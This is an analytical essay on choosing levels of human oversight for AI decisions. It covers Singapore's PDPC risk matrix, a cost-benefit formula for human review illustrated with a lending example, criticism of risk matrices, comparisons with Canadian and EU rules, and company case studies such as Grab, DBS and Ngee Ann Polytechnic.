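A navigation system can be both human-in-the-loop and human-over-the-loop, because a trip involves more than one decision. The choice of the initial route is human-in-the-loop, because the system waits for the driver to pick one. If the system later switches to a faster road by itself and the driver can overrule it, that decision is human-over-the-loop. If it only suggests the faster road and waits for the driver to tap the screen, the decision is human-in-the-loop. An organisation should therefore assign a level to each decision rather than to the whole product.

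The test also helps identify arrangements that sound stricter than they are. Suppose the lender's staff have 24 hours to object to a refusal before the letter goes out automatically. On busy days, more letters will go out without anyone having read them. Even if the lender calls this arrangement human approval, it is human-over-the-loop, because a refusal goes out unless someone objects.

The PDPC labels the shop's recommendation system human-out-of-the-loop, even though nothing gets bought unless the customer acts. The decision under assessment is the shop's choice of what to recommend, and the recommendation appears whether or not anyone approves it. The PDPC treats the customer's freedom not to buy as a reason to rate the severity as low. Keeping the human-out-of-the-loop label seems right, because if the shop also described its customers as the human overseers, it would be using that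 freedom twice, first to lower the severity and then to claim a safeguard.

Customers are also poorly placed to oversee the system, because they see only their own recommendations, don't know what it left out and can't change the model. The customer who accepts 52 sugary drinks a year is using the very freedom that the PDPC relies on. Similarly, a refused applicant is free to try another lender. That limits the loss from a wrong refusal, and the S$1,500 in the lending example already allows for a more expensive loan elsewhere, but it doesn't provide any oversight of the first lender's AI.

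### When human review is worth its cost

In ISAGO, the World Economic Forum suggests human-in-the-loop when human judgement can significantly improve a decision, such as the price to bid for a million-dollar commodity. "Significantly" needs a measure. A simple one compares the harm that a review can be expected to prevent with the cost of the review. Reviewing a case pays when:

p × S × c > k

Here p is the probability that the AI is wrong, S is the harm an error causes, c is the share of errors that review catches, and k is the cost of one review. The formula is not the PDPC's, and the numbers below are invented.

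The lender's AI wrongly refuses 2% of applicants, at an average harm of S$1,500. If reviewers catch 60% of these errors, a review prevents 0.02 × S$1,500 × 0.6 = S$18 of harm on average. If it costs S$12, it is worth doing. The lender could also review only the 2,000 applications about which the AI is least certain. Suppose that these contain 70% of the errors, which is 140 out of 200:

| Applications reviewed each month | Harm prevented | Cost of review | Net benefit | Harm remaining |
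|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | S$0 | S$0 | S$0 | S$300,000 |
| All 10,000 | S$180,000 | S$120,000 | S$60,000 | S$120,000 |
| The 2,000 least certain | S$126,000 | S$24,000 | S$102,000 | S$174,000 |

Reviewing the other 8,000 applications would cost S$96,000 and prevent only S$54,000 of harm. The lender gets more for its money by sending the doubtful cases to a person and letting the AI decide the rest. The World Economic Forum classes this use of a confidence threshold as human-over-the-loop, and DBS Bank sorts its money-laundering alerts in a similar way. The lender's system is a mixture if judged by what happens when nobody acts, with a human in the loop for 2,000 applications and none for the other 8,000.

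The lender could also choose which cases to review by outcome instead of confidence. The calculation includes only harm from wrong refusals, which reviewing approvals can't prevent. If 3,000 of the applications are refusals, reviewing only those would prevent the same S$180,000 of harm for S$36,000. Reviewing approvals makes sense only as protection against loans that people can't afford, a harm not included in these figures.

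Full review saves the lender money only if the catch rate, c, is above 40%. At that rate, the expected saving per application (0.02 × S$1,500 × 0.4 = S$12) equals the cost of checking it. Reviewing only the 2,000 least certain applications breaks even at about 11%, because errors are much more common among them. Few organisations know their catch rate, and measured rates give little reason to assume it is high.

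#### Decisions that the reviewer spoils

So far the reviewer can only help. In practice, reviewers also change decisions that were right. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, separates four outcomes of a review: the person corrects an error, accepts an error, needlessly changes a correct output, or passes an unresolved case to someone else. To include needless changes, let f be the chance that a reviewer spoils a correct decision and D the harm from doing so. Review then pays when:

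p × S × c − (1 − p) × f × D > k

Suppose the lender's reviewers wrongly overturn only one correct decision in 200, and each of these mistakes also costs S$1,500. Across 9,800 correct decisions, they would make 49 mistakes, costing S$73,500. The benefit of reviewing every application would fall from S$180,000 to S$106,500, which is less than the S$120,000 the reviews cost. Reviewing only the 2,000 least certain applications would still be well worth the cost. The reviewers would wrongly overturn about nine decisions, and the benefit would be about S$112,000 for S$24,000, although they might make more mistakes than that on hard cases.

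Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, proved that handing a group of cases to a reviewer raises overall accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the model on those cases. The lender's AI decides 98% of all applications correctly, but only 93% of the 2,000 it is least certain about. If a loan officer who is right 95% of the time decided every application afresh, errors would rise from 200 to 500. If the same officer decided only the 2,000 uncertain cases, errors on them would fall from 140 to 100.

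They also tested review rules on a model that predicts when the Columbia River is warm enough to harm salmon. They counted a missed warm day as equal to 100 expert reviews and a false alarm as equal to three. A rule that sent about 75% of days to an expert had a loss equal to 1.24 reviews per day, roughly twice the loss of a fully automatic system adjusted for those weights (0.60). A simple rule based on the model's confidence sent 31% of days to an expert and had a loss of 0.42. In this test, human review improved on the automatic system only when the rule chose the days well.

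Choosing the right level of human involvement gets harder when conditions change. When Yu and colleagues moved the model to ten other river stations, the data looked so unfamiliar that their safeguard flagged every case. Sending everything to an expert was the cheapest policy at eight of the stations, but only on the assumption that the expert was always right and had unlimited time. If a lender entered a new market, its 2,000 "least certain" applications could no longer contain close to 70% of the errors.

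An AI can also be confidently wrong. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of error checks in the main US food assistance programme, compared reviewing only the cases that AI flagged with doing so alongside ordinary review. When reviewers corrected 60% of the real errors flagged, reviewing only flagged cases brought 17 jurisdictions to their target, and adding ordinary review brought 24. When reviewers corrected all of them, the numbers were 21 and 27. Ordinary review finds some of the errors that the AI doesn't flag. For S$2,400 a month, the lender could review a random sample of 200 from its 8,000 unreviewed applications and have some chance of noticing such errors.

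#### Applying the formula to rare, grave harms

Rearranging the formula shows that review is worth its cost when p is greater than k ÷ (S × c). The PDPC does not specify where low probability ends and high probability begins, and the lender could use this threshold as one way to decide. The threshold falls as severity rises, from 1.3% for the average wrong refusal to just under 0.1% for the ten applicants a month who lose S$20,500 because a home purchase falls through.

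Those ten are 0.1% of all applicants, which puts them almost exactly at the break-even point. Reviewing every application for their sake alone would cost S$12 per review and prevent S$12.30 of harm. If the catch rate were 58% instead of 60%, each review would cost more than the harm it prevented. The lender would gain little from arguing about whether this cell "is" human-in-the-loop, since a difference of two percentage points can reverse the answer.

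The lender would do better to find out who is at risk of the larger loss, which it could do by asking on the application form whether the loan is for a home purchase. If 500 applicants say yes and all ten of the worst cases are among them, reviewing those 500 would prevent S$123,000 of harm at a cost of S$6,000. The chance of a grave error was low across all applicants, but it is 2% in this group. A grave harm that is rare across the whole system may be fairly common in a small group that the organisation can identify in advance.

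The formula also treats every case as separate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) covers systems in which one unreviewed error leads to others. If the harm from each action is a third of the cost of reviewing it, the simple formula gives a recommended review rate of zero, but the book's example, in which errors spread, gives a rate of about a fifth. Refusing one applicant doesn't normally cause another refusal, but it could if the lender retrained its AI on the AI's own decisions.

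#### What a price on harm leaves out

The biggest omission is that the lender pays for review while applicants bear most of the harm. Reviewing 2,000 applications instead of all 10,000 saves the lender S$96,000 but leaves applicants S$54,000 worse off, even though the total cost falls. A lender that counted only its own costs might review nothing.

A total also doesn't show who is harmed. The 60 wrong refusals among the applications that are easy for the AI could mostly affect self-employed people, whom it misjudges with high confidence. And some people would object to being refused by a machine with no human involved, even if its error rate were lower than a person's. Any value an organisation put on that objection would be little more than a guess.

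One answer is to set limits before doing the calculations. Lonkar, whose framework is theoretical, proposes acceptance limits for critical errors that apply however good the average is elsewhere. The lender might set a limit of 100 people wrongly refused a month. Leaving spoiled decisions aside, reviewing the 2,000 least certain applications would leave 116 people wrongly refused, so that option fails even though it is the cheapest. Reviewing every refusal would leave 80, which is within the limit.

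## What four boxes lose and what finer scales add

The lender could compare review policies because it had figures for its errors and losses. The matrix reduces those figures to "high" or "low" on each axis. Risk analysts criticised grids like this long before Singapore published one, and the grids they criticised usually had more than four cells.

### Lost detail and reversed rankings

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, studied tables that turn ratings for frequency and severity into a priority. He concluded that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. They can give two very different risks the same rating, and sometimes give the smaller risk the higher rating.

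The argument measures a risk by multiplying its probability by its severity, which is the expected harm of the lending example. The PDPC doesn't commit itself to this measure, but it is a reasonable way to check what a two-by-two grid can do. Suppose that both axes run from 0 to 1 and that "high" starts at 0.5:

| Cell | Lowest expected harm | Highest expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Both low | 0 | 0.25 |
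| One high, one low | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both high | 0.25 | 1 |

A risk that is high on both axes is always at least as large as one that is low on both. Risks in the mixed cells, which are high on one axis and low on the other, overlap in size with risks in every other cell. If risks are spread evenly over the grid, only one random pair in eight has one risk in the high-high cell and the other in the low-low cell, and these are the only pairs the grid is certain to order correctly. In another quarter of pairs, both risks fall in the same cell, so the grid can't order them.

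A risk with a probability and severity of 0.51 each lands in the high-high cell, with an expected harm of 0.26. A risk with a probability of 0.49 and a severity of 1.0, the worst possible, lands in a lower cell because its probability is just under the cutoff, yet its expected harm is 0.49, nearly twice as much. An organisation that required human approval only in the high-high cell would check the smaller risk but not the larger one.

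If a grave harm deserves more weight than expected harm gives it, the matrix looks even worse, because the second risk is almost as likely as the first and about twice as severe.

A risk drawn at random from a mixed cell has a larger expected harm than one drawn at random from the high-high cell only about 2% of the time. By that measure, the reversal is not a serious defect.

But in practice, more severe harms tend to be rarer, and Cox showed that a matrix can then do worse than random guessing. Suppose each risk's probability and severity add up to 0.75. Risks in the low-low cell then have an expected harm between 0.125 and 0.14, while those in the mixed cells have less than 0.125. Anyone who treated the mixed cells as more serious would get every comparison between a mixed-cell risk and a low-low risk wrong, while a coin toss would get half of them right.

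The lender example shows a mild form of this problem. Each month 1.9% of its applicants lose S$500 and 0.1% lose S$20,500. If the matrix divides probability at 1.5% and severity at S$10,000, both harms land in mixed cells, so it doesn't rank one above the other. Yet the larger loss has more than twice the expected harm, at S$20.50 per application compared with S$9.50.

### Where the lines go

The cells assigned to the two risks in the worked example also depend heavily on the cut at 0.5. If the organisation lowered the cut to 0.48, the larger risk would move into the high-high cell with the smaller one. If it raised the cut to 0.52, the smaller risk would drop to the low-low cell without any change in the system.

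Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel found the same weakness in larger grids from the oil and gas industry. According to JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*, a trade journal's summary of their paper, they changed the width of the categories in steps and tracked how the risks ranked. In most of the scoring schemes they tried, a small change in the ranges could change the priorities greatly. They also reviewed 30 industry papers that promoted matrices as best practice. Five of these gave the worst risks the lowest scores and the rest gave them the highest, and that choice could itself change the ranking. They found no published study showing that matrices improve decisions.

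Cox also worked out rules that a sensible matrix should follow, which Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains for non-specialists. The weakest is that every risk in the top category should be larger than every risk in the bottom one. This means a top-category cell cannot share an edge with a bottom-category cell. Lines of equal expected harm slope downwards across the grid, so near a shared edge some points in the bottom-category cell would carry more risk than some points in the top-category cell. A matrix therefore needs at least three categories.

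Singapore's three levels of involvement could serve as these categories. An organisation would satisfy the rule if it chose human-in-the-loop for the high-high cell, human-over-the-loop for the mixed cells and human-out-of-the-loop for the low-low cell. The PDPC's food shop example points to a different arrangement, because it puts human-out-of-the-loop in both low-severity cells, one of which borders the high-high cell. An organisation that combined this with human approval in the high-high cell would break the rule. A harm with a severity of 0.49 that was certain to happen would get no oversight, while the risk at 0.51 on both axes, with about half the expected harm, would need a person's approval.

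Another of Cox's rules is that a small change should not move a risk straight from the bottom category to the top. No two-by-two grid can satisfy it. A risk that rises from 0.49 to 0.51 on both axes jumps from low-low to high-high, although its expected harm rises only from 0.24 to 0.26.

The PDPC left the cells blank in its general figure, so whoever fills them in is responsible for these faults. An organisation can avoid the worst of them by not basing its decision on the cell alone. *The Matrix Reloaded*, a guide by the consultancy Risktec that defends matrices, similarly advises that the exact cell should not matter too much, and that a more detailed method is appropriate if a decision depends on it. For Singapore's matrix, that means calculating the risk of anything in a mixed cell or close to a line.

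### Larger grids

The obvious fix is to add rows and columns. With five equal bands on each axis, the matrix ranks the two risks from the worked example correctly, because both fall in the third probability band but one falls in the third severity band and the other in the fifth.

Other reversals remain. A risk at 0.41 on both axes scores 3 × 3 = 9, with an expected harm of 0.17, while one with a probability of 0.39 and a severity of 0.79 scores 2 × 4 = 8, with an expected harm of 0.31. No rectangular grid can eliminate these reversals, because lines of equal expected harm are curved and cell edges are straight.

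Multiplying band numbers can also give very different risks the same score. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of measures for general-purpose AI, describes a five-by-five matrix with example anchors. Likelihood runs from under 1% to over 90%, and severity from mild inconvenience to a death or more than US$10 million in damage. A near-certain inconvenience (5 × 1) and a death with a probability under 1% (1 × 5) both score 5. This scoring makes a death only five times as bad as an inconvenience, which few people would accept.

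The bottom likelihood band, "under 1%", is also far too wide for a system that makes many decisions. At 10,000 decisions a month, it covers both a 0.9% chance of harm, which means 90 people a month, and a one-in-a-million chance, which means one person about every eight years. An organisation with high volumes would do better to put its extra bands at the low end of the probability axis than to divide the axis evenly.

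*The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) suggests replacing the numbers in such matrices with descriptive labels. That removes the false arithmetic, but two assessors can still understand "high" differently. In a comment on the Eight to Late article, Glen Alleman described another solution, from human spaceflight. For each class of risk, such as the propulsion system, his programme defined all five levels of both axes in specific engineering terms, and a risk board gathered evidence before placing any risk on the matrix. This takes more work than labelling a box "high", and much of the benefit probably comes from the definitions and the evidence, which an organisation could also use with four cells.

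Some AI developers also include basic risk matrices in the policies they publish for their most advanced models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) criticises such policies for sorting complicated risks into a few simple categories, which makes it hard to tell how severe a risk is or to notice an unexpected one.

### How consistently people rate risks

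We have so far assumed that the ratings are correct. Cox warned that they may not be, because people have to interpret uncertain consequences and may give opposite ratings to the same risk. Experiments support his warning.

In *Do experts agree when assessing risks?*, Karanikas and Kaspers (2016) asked ten accident investigators at a large European airline to judge the worst outcome, the most credible outcome and the level of risk for each of 12 real events. The investigators' agreement was low to moderate, although the events were in their own line of work.

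A larger study tested whether more elaborate methods help. Carvalho and Melo, in *Semi-quantitative Approach in Risk Assessment*, asked 44 analysts to assess six hazards at an airbag factory, including noise and being hit by a fork-lift truck. The analysts all worked from the same descriptions, pictures and videos, and used four methods, from a three-by-three matrix to schemes with three or four variables on scales of five or six levels. Five months later, 39 of them repeated the assessments.

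In most cases agreement was below 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect, both between different analysts using the same method and for the same analysts five months apart. The two researchers classed this as low. Experience and expertise made no apparent difference. The results give little support to the idea that a more complicated scoring scheme or a more senior assessor would solve the problem.

Reading a finished matrix is a separate skill. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised experiments about hypothetical floods, with 2,699 members of the UK public. In the first, people who saw a standard five-by-five matrix answered an average of 7.6 out of 18 comparison questions correctly. People who read a short paragraph instead averaged 7.2, and the difference was not statistically significant.

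In the second experiment, each level was five times the one below it, so the researchers changed the axis labels from 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 to 1, 5, 25, 125, 625. The average score rose from 7.6 to 10.4. *Which risk should I fix?*, a leaflet from the same research group, the Winton Centre, promotes a redesigned matrix with these labels and with cells that grow with the risk. People who used that matrix got about 11 questions right. But people who saw ordinary cells with the same labels and the same explanations on the axes scored 10.9, so the labels accounted for nearly all of the improvement.

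A company using Singapore's matrix can improve it most easily by writing real figures on the axes. A colleague learns much more from "above 1.5% of applications" and "above S$10,000" than from "high".

The Winton Centre also reports that people prefer to move a risk from one coloured cell to another, even when another choice would reduce risk more. Highly numerate people showed this bias most. The lender could show the same bias even without colours. It might prefer cutting wrong refusals from 1.6% to 1.4%, which crosses its own line, to cutting them from 4% to 2%, which does not, although the second cut would spare ten times as many people.

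#### Ratings of AI harms

Recent studies of AI have found both very poor and very good agreement among raters. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot replies to invented mental health messages. The psychiatrists used five-point scales for eight qualities, including the severity and likelihood of harm, the two dimensions of Singapore's matrix. They first had a 90-minute training session on the scales, with some practice examples.

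The psychiatrists still disagreed. The reliability of a single rater was 0.19 for severity and 0.16 for likelihood, where anything below 0.40 counts as poor. Averaging the three raters' scores raised these figures only to 0.41 and 0.37. The low figures may partly reflect a lack of variety in the replies, because reliability drops when most ratings are near one end of the scale, and one psychiatrist averaged more than 4.7 out of 5 on both harm scales. But interviews also revealed real differences in approach. One psychiatrist asked first whether a reply could hurt someone, while another worried that a safe but cold reply would drive a person away. Across all eight qualities, the psychiatrists disagreed more about replies on suicide and self-harm than about those on attention disorders.

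The psychiatrists' severity and likelihood ratings had a correlation of 0.91, the most awkward result for a two-axis matrix. They seem to have formed one overall impression of danger and used it for both ratings. If the lender's staff did the same, nearly everything would land in the low-low or high-high cell, leaving the mixed cells, where the choice of oversight is hardest, almost empty. Asking different people to rate the two axes, or measuring probability from records, would make this less likely.

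*Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol for payments by AI agents, had a much better result. Eight people from universities and industry rated 25 threats, though not everyone rated every threat. They answered 21 narrower questions about each threat instead of choosing a severity band, and the researchers calculated the band from the answers. The calculated band matched the one derived from one original rater's answers in 111 of 120 ratings (92.5%).

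The two tasks are too different to compare directly, since the security raters were assessing a fixed technical design and the psychiatrists were judging how a distressed stranger might react. Matching the original rater also doesn't prove that rater was right. Still, the security study suggests that people agree more when they answer specific questions than when they pick a level, which is the main argument for a questionnaire.

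Large panels of experts also face the problem of where to draw lines. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts about 24 types of AI risk over five years. On average, the experts gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if current practices continued. The researchers cautioned that 10% was only a reference level and that small changes to the severity scale could move individual risks across it. The scale was also coarse, since "severe" physical harm went up to a million deaths while the level below it stopped at 99 casualties.

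In their method, the experts spread their probability for each risk across the severity levels instead of picking one level. A company could do this with only four cells. The lender, for example, could record a 1.9% chance of a small loss and a 0.1% chance of a large one, and would no longer have to choose between the average and the worst case.

### Criticism and defence of Singapore's version

The general case against matrices applies to Singapore's with some force, but much of the criticism of the Model Framework is about other issues. In *Governing intelligence*, a study of Singapore's approach to AI in a Cambridge University Press journal, Allen, Loo and Luna Campoverde (2025) describe the section on human involvement as a structured way to match oversight to potential harm. However, they question whether Singapore's voluntary rules will provide enough protection as AI spreads, and suggest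 that a more enforceable structure would help with long-term accountability.

*Governing intelligence* makes an objection about enforcement, that companies can ignore the matrix, which is not evidence that the matrix is too simple. The same objection would apply to a voluntary matrix with a hundred cells, and making the four-cell matrix compulsory would not fix reversed rankings.

Allen and colleagues note that Singapore somewhat undermined the claim that its Model Framework is general by writing a separate framework for generative AI. The matrix is a good example of the Model Framework's limited scope, since it covers only decisions.

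The 2019 notes *Singapore's AI Governance Framework* and the Non-Profit Working Group on AI's response, which comment directly on this part of the framework, focus more on missing instructions than on the number of cells. A five-by-five grid would not supply those instructions, and its 25 blank cells would, if anything, be harder to use than four.

The first point in the matrix's defence is that the PDPC itself cautions, in the second edition, that the matrix leaves some factors out. That edition contains no instruction to stop the analysis once an organisation has found its cell. Allen and colleagues describe the Model Framework as a baseline that organisations of any sector or size can adopt and adapt, and they count flexibility among its recognised strengths.

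The matrix is also simple enough for a firm without a risk department, which may never fill in a long assessment but can ask how bad a mistake would be and how often mistakes happen. A crude assessment is better than none, at least if it sends the clearly dangerous systems to someone who can look more closely.

This defence is weaker for the framework's intended users, organisations that deploy AI at scale, because many of them can handle more than two questions. The research firm Forrester judged in its commentary, *Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework*, that adoption might challenge all but the largest organisations, even with the PDPC's case library and assessment tools. The matrix is easy to draw, but finding the error rates and losses behind it takes work, and a small firm that skips that work has only recorded a guess.

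### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making turns an assessment into a required human role, which Singapore's matrix does not do. It binds federal government departments that use automated systems to make or support decisions about people and businesses. A department first completes the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire with roughly a hundred questions about the project, the system, the decision, its effects, the data and the safeguards in place.

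The answers produce a score as a percentage of the maximum, and the score sets one of four impact levels. In the directive as amended in 2025, the level determines what people have to do:

| Score | Impact level | Typical effects | Required human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–25% | I | Little or none, brief and reversible | The system may decide without direct human involvement |
| 26–50% | II | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | The system may decide without direct human involvement |
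| 51–75% | III | High, lasting and hard to reverse | A human makes the final decision |
| 76–100% | IV | Very high, irreversible | A human makes the final decision |

The finer scale includes reversibility in the definition of each level, while the PDPC put it in a footnote. Two departments that give the same answers get the same level, and neither can draw the line between high and low wherever suits it. Departments also have to publish their results, so outsiders can dispute a particular answer instead of a one-word rating. The level also determines other duties, such as how fully the department must explain a decision.

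For human involvement, though, the hundred questions lead to only two outcomes, because Levels I and II share one rule and Levels III and IV share another. A department may let the system decide at a score of 50% but not at 51%. The questionnaire explains better than a matrix why a system falls on one side of that cutoff, but its result is just as sensitive to where the cutoff is set.

The scoring also has a version of the circularity described earlier. If a department earns at least 80% of the available points for safeguards, the tool deducts 15% from the system's impact score. A system that scored 55% would then fall to level II and no longer need a human to make the final decision. The safeguards that earn points include a way for staff to override the system, so a department could use credit for human control to justify less human involvement. To avoid this, it could use the score before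 the deduction to decide who should make the final decision.

The questionnaire mostly moves arbitrary judgement to the government office that chose the questions and their weights, rather than removing it. That works reasonably well for departments that make similar decisions about benefits, permits and immigration. It would be harder to write one set of weights for the PDPC's intended users, who range from hospitals and airlines to food shops. The questionnaire would also be too long for a food shop, whose answer is obvious after one question.

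### The European Union's list of high-risk uses

The EU AI Act relies mainly on a list of uses instead of a score or matrix. An AI system that assesses people's creditworthiness is generally high-risk, so the lender's system would be too, whether it wrongly refused 2% of applicants or 0.2%. The food shop's recommendations would not normally be on the list. Using a list spares companies from estimating probability, but high accuracy then does little to lower a system's risk classification. *CORTEX* (2025), a proposal for scoring AI risks, argues that the Act's broad categories leave no room for finer distinctions.

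The Act's detail is in the requirements that follow from a system's category. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) counts 87 separate requirements for high-risk systems, 18 of them in the article on risk management alone. Under the article on human oversight, providers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, interpret their output, disregard or override it, and stop the system safely. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. Organisations that deploy the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

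The EU AI Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision, so human-over-the-loop oversight can be enough. The exception is certain uses of remote biometric identification, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. In the EU, a lender would have to make human oversight possible, but would still have to work out how many loan refusals its staff should read.

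The rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, which could push the date to December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring.

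## How organisations say they made the choice

The PDPC assigned no level of oversight to the high-severity cells, so an organisation that wants a precedent has to look at how others chose. Most of the published accounts date from 2020. They appear as examples in the second edition of the Model Framework, in the compendium that accompanied it, and in a second volume that the PDPC released on 15 October that year. Ten of the cases in the framework and the first volume deal with human involvement:

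| Organisation | What the AI does | Level named |
|---|---|---|
| Grab | Matches passengers with drivers | Human-out-of-the-loop |
| UCARE.AI | Estimates hospital bills | Human-out-of-the-loop (in 2019 only) |
| DBS Bank | Filters money-laundering alerts | Human-over-the-loop |
| Ngee Ann Polytechnic | Selects applicants for interview | Human-over-the-loop |
| Visa | Scores payment cards by likely use for travel | Human-over-the-loop |
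| HSBC | Scores loan applicants | Human-in-the-loop |
| MSD | Flags employees who may leave | Human-in-the-loop |
| Omada Health | Suggests messages for health coaches to send | Human-in-the-loop |
| Suade Labs | Helps financial firms follow regulations | Human-in-the-loop |
| Callsign | Checks the identity of its clients' customers | Depends on the client |

### Leaving humans out: Grab and UCARE.AI

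Grab, a Singapore-based ride-hailing and delivery company, uses AI to allocate trips, partly according to drivers' preferences, such as where they like to start and end the day. According to the PDPC, Grab considered the scale of the task (over 5,000 allocations a minute) and the severity and probability of harm to users if the AI performed poorly. It concluded that people couldn't make that many allocations in time, and that a poor allocation often causes "little or no harm to life". It therefore left humans out of the loop but continued to review the model's performance.

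The number of trips is a convincing reason not to have a person approve each match. If a dispatcher needed ten seconds to check each one, Grab would need more than 800 dispatchers working at any moment. But as with high-speed trading, this doesn't rule out human-over-the-loop oversight, where a supervisor could step in when cancellations or waiting times jump. Grab's continuous review may amount to much the same thing, and the PDPC doesn't explain why the company chose the lower level of oversight.

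The argument from harm is narrower, because allocation also affects how much drivers earn. In July 2020 Indonesia's competition regulator fined Grab's local business 30 billion rupiah, about US$2 million. The regulator alleged that Grab favoured drivers who rented cars from a partner company, partly by adjusting its algorithm to give them more rides (KrASIA, *Grab Indonesia wins legal battle against competition watchdog*). Grab replied that it promotes orders for drivers who give good service, and that the partner's drivers were entitled to the same benefits as everyone else (The Jakarta Post, *Business watchdog fines Grab Rp30b for unfair business practices*, 2020).

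A lower court found no discrimination and cancelled the ruling against Grab, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision in April 2021 (Damazo-Santos, 2021, *Grab Indonesia wins in Supreme Court over discriminatory practices fine*). The dispute still illustrates a harm that an assessment of danger to life would miss. A driver loses very little from one unfavourable allocation but could lose a lot of income from thousands of them, much as the food shop's customer can be harmed by a year of sugary drinks.

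UCARE.AI, a Singapore start-up, predicts bills for patients at four hospitals owned by Parkway Pantai. In the first edition of the Model Framework, the PDPC acknowledged possible concerns about a "human-out-of-the-loop" system, but said the algorithm was designed to be human-centric. It then described a manual override protocol for safely terminating the algorithms. This conflicts with the "human-out-of-the-loop" label, which by definition rules out a human override.

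The label makes more sense if it applies only to individual estimates, which nobody has to approve, and the override applies to the whole system. But almost any software can be shut down, so an organisation that claims to have an override should specify whether its staff can correct a single decision or only turn the whole system off.

The PDPC didn't name a level of human oversight in its fuller account of UCARE.AI in the 2020 compendium. By then, financial counsellors were going through the estimates with patients before or on the day of admission, and admission staff could send the company feedback on predictions. The predictor had been running since November 2018, with no customer complaints and an "average aggregate accuracy of 82%". The PDPC doesn't define that measure, so patients can't tell from it how much a bill might differ from the estimate.

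Parkway also guaranteed the quoted price for six procedures, including the removal of tonsils and gallbladders, even if the patient later needed additional treatment. If the AI's estimate is too low, the hospital bears the loss. This reduces the severity of an error for the patient without adding a reviewer, though it doesn't obviously help a patient whose estimate is too high. Organisations can easily overlook this option if they consider only how closely people should supervise the AI.

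### Humans over the loop, and the cases they never see

In DBS's case, a rule-based system generates the alerts, and staff in the bank's transaction surveillance unit evaluate them, as Forbes (2020) described. The AI filter estimates how likely each alert is to be a false alarm. Staff review an alert unless the filter rates it very likely to be a false alarm, and they examine alerts with a high risk rating in detail.

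DBS is the only organisation in the first compendium that names the matrix as part of its reasoning. The PDPC reports that the bank considered the matrix "among other things", and weighed efficiency against what seems to be the risk of dismissing alerts about genuinely suspicious transactions. The PDPC does not report which cell DBS chose or how the bank estimated probability or severity.

The matrix also does not fit this decision well. It covers harm to the person or organisation that a decision is about, but when the filter wrongly dismisses an alert, that person is a money launderer, who benefits. The harm falls on the launderer's victims, the public and perhaps the bank. DBS was right to consider that harm, but it had to read the matrix more broadly than the PDPC defines it to do so.

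"Human-over-the-loop" describes DBS's system only as a whole. Humans are out of the loop for the alerts that the filter dismisses and in the loop for the rest. The bank's most worrying error, dismissing an alert about real money laundering, therefore falls among the alerts that nobody reads. DBS spent almost two years developing and testing the filter, which should have reduced this risk. Regularly checking a sample of dismissed alerts would help to measure the risk that remains, but the PDPC doesn't mention whether the bank does this.

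Ngee Ann Polytechnic, a Singapore college, has an early admissions exercise that lets students apply before they receive their final grades. In July 2019 it piloted an AI tool called EVA, which reads applicants' written statements for three of its schools and selects people to interview. Lecturers then re-read the statements of everyone EVA did not select, and can still invite them. The polytechnic said it included this review because the process directly affects students, especially those who miss out.

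Humans are therefore in the loop for EVA's rejections, but its invitations need no approval at that stage. A mistaken rejection is the worst error for an applicant, while a mistaken invitation mainly wastes some interview time. The lender would have the same design if it reviewed only its refusals.

The safeguard used up most of the time the polytechnic might have saved. Staff used to spend 470 hours reading more than 4,000 applications, about seven minutes each. EVA processes them in two hours, but the schools saved only 135 hours, presumably because lecturers still had to read most of the applications.

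EVA was 76% accurate. At that rate, it would misjudge about 960 of 4,000 applications. The PDPC doesn't report how many of the errors were mistaken rejections, or how many applicants the lecturers saved from rejection. The second figure would show what the human review achieved. The PDPC does report that 92% of applicants were satisfied, according to feedback collected after their online chats with EVA.

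The insurer Sompo made a similar choice, described in the PDPC's second volume. Its AI sorts personal accident claims by how suspicious they look. Low-risk claims go straight to payment, and a special investigation unit decides the high-risk ones. Between 10% and 20% of customers received their money within minutes. In the same volume, Microsoft suggests that a bot processing insurance claims may need a human in the loop, because a claim can be complex and a rejection can harm the claimant. The two companies use different labels, but their reasoning is compatible because Sompo lets its AI act alone only to pay claims.

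Visa's system, Travel Predict, gives each payment card a score for how likely its holder is to use it for travel. Banks combine the scores with other information, such as the success of past promotions, and decide which customers get travel offers. When deciding how much human oversight the system needed, Visa considered how much the AI mattered to cardholders and how it affected the banks' marketing campaigns. It also considered that people could not review forecasts for millions of cards by hand.

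A missed travel offer is about as harmless as an unwanted snack, for which the PDPC accepted human-out-of-the-loop. Visa named a higher level of human oversight because its score goes to a bank rather than directly to the customer. The bank could equally call the arrangement human-in-the-loop, since no offer goes out until the bank acts. When one company supplies the AI and another uses it, they should agree on whose decision the label describes.

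### Humans in the loop, for four different reasons

HSBC said it takes a generally cautious, human-in-the-loop approach to all its AI systems because it has a large customer base and faces strong regulatory scrutiny. For loans, staff consider the AI's score together with the applicant's debt-to-income ratio, credit history and other warning signs. If a customer appeals, the bank reviews the reasoning behind the score and may use the feedback to update the model.

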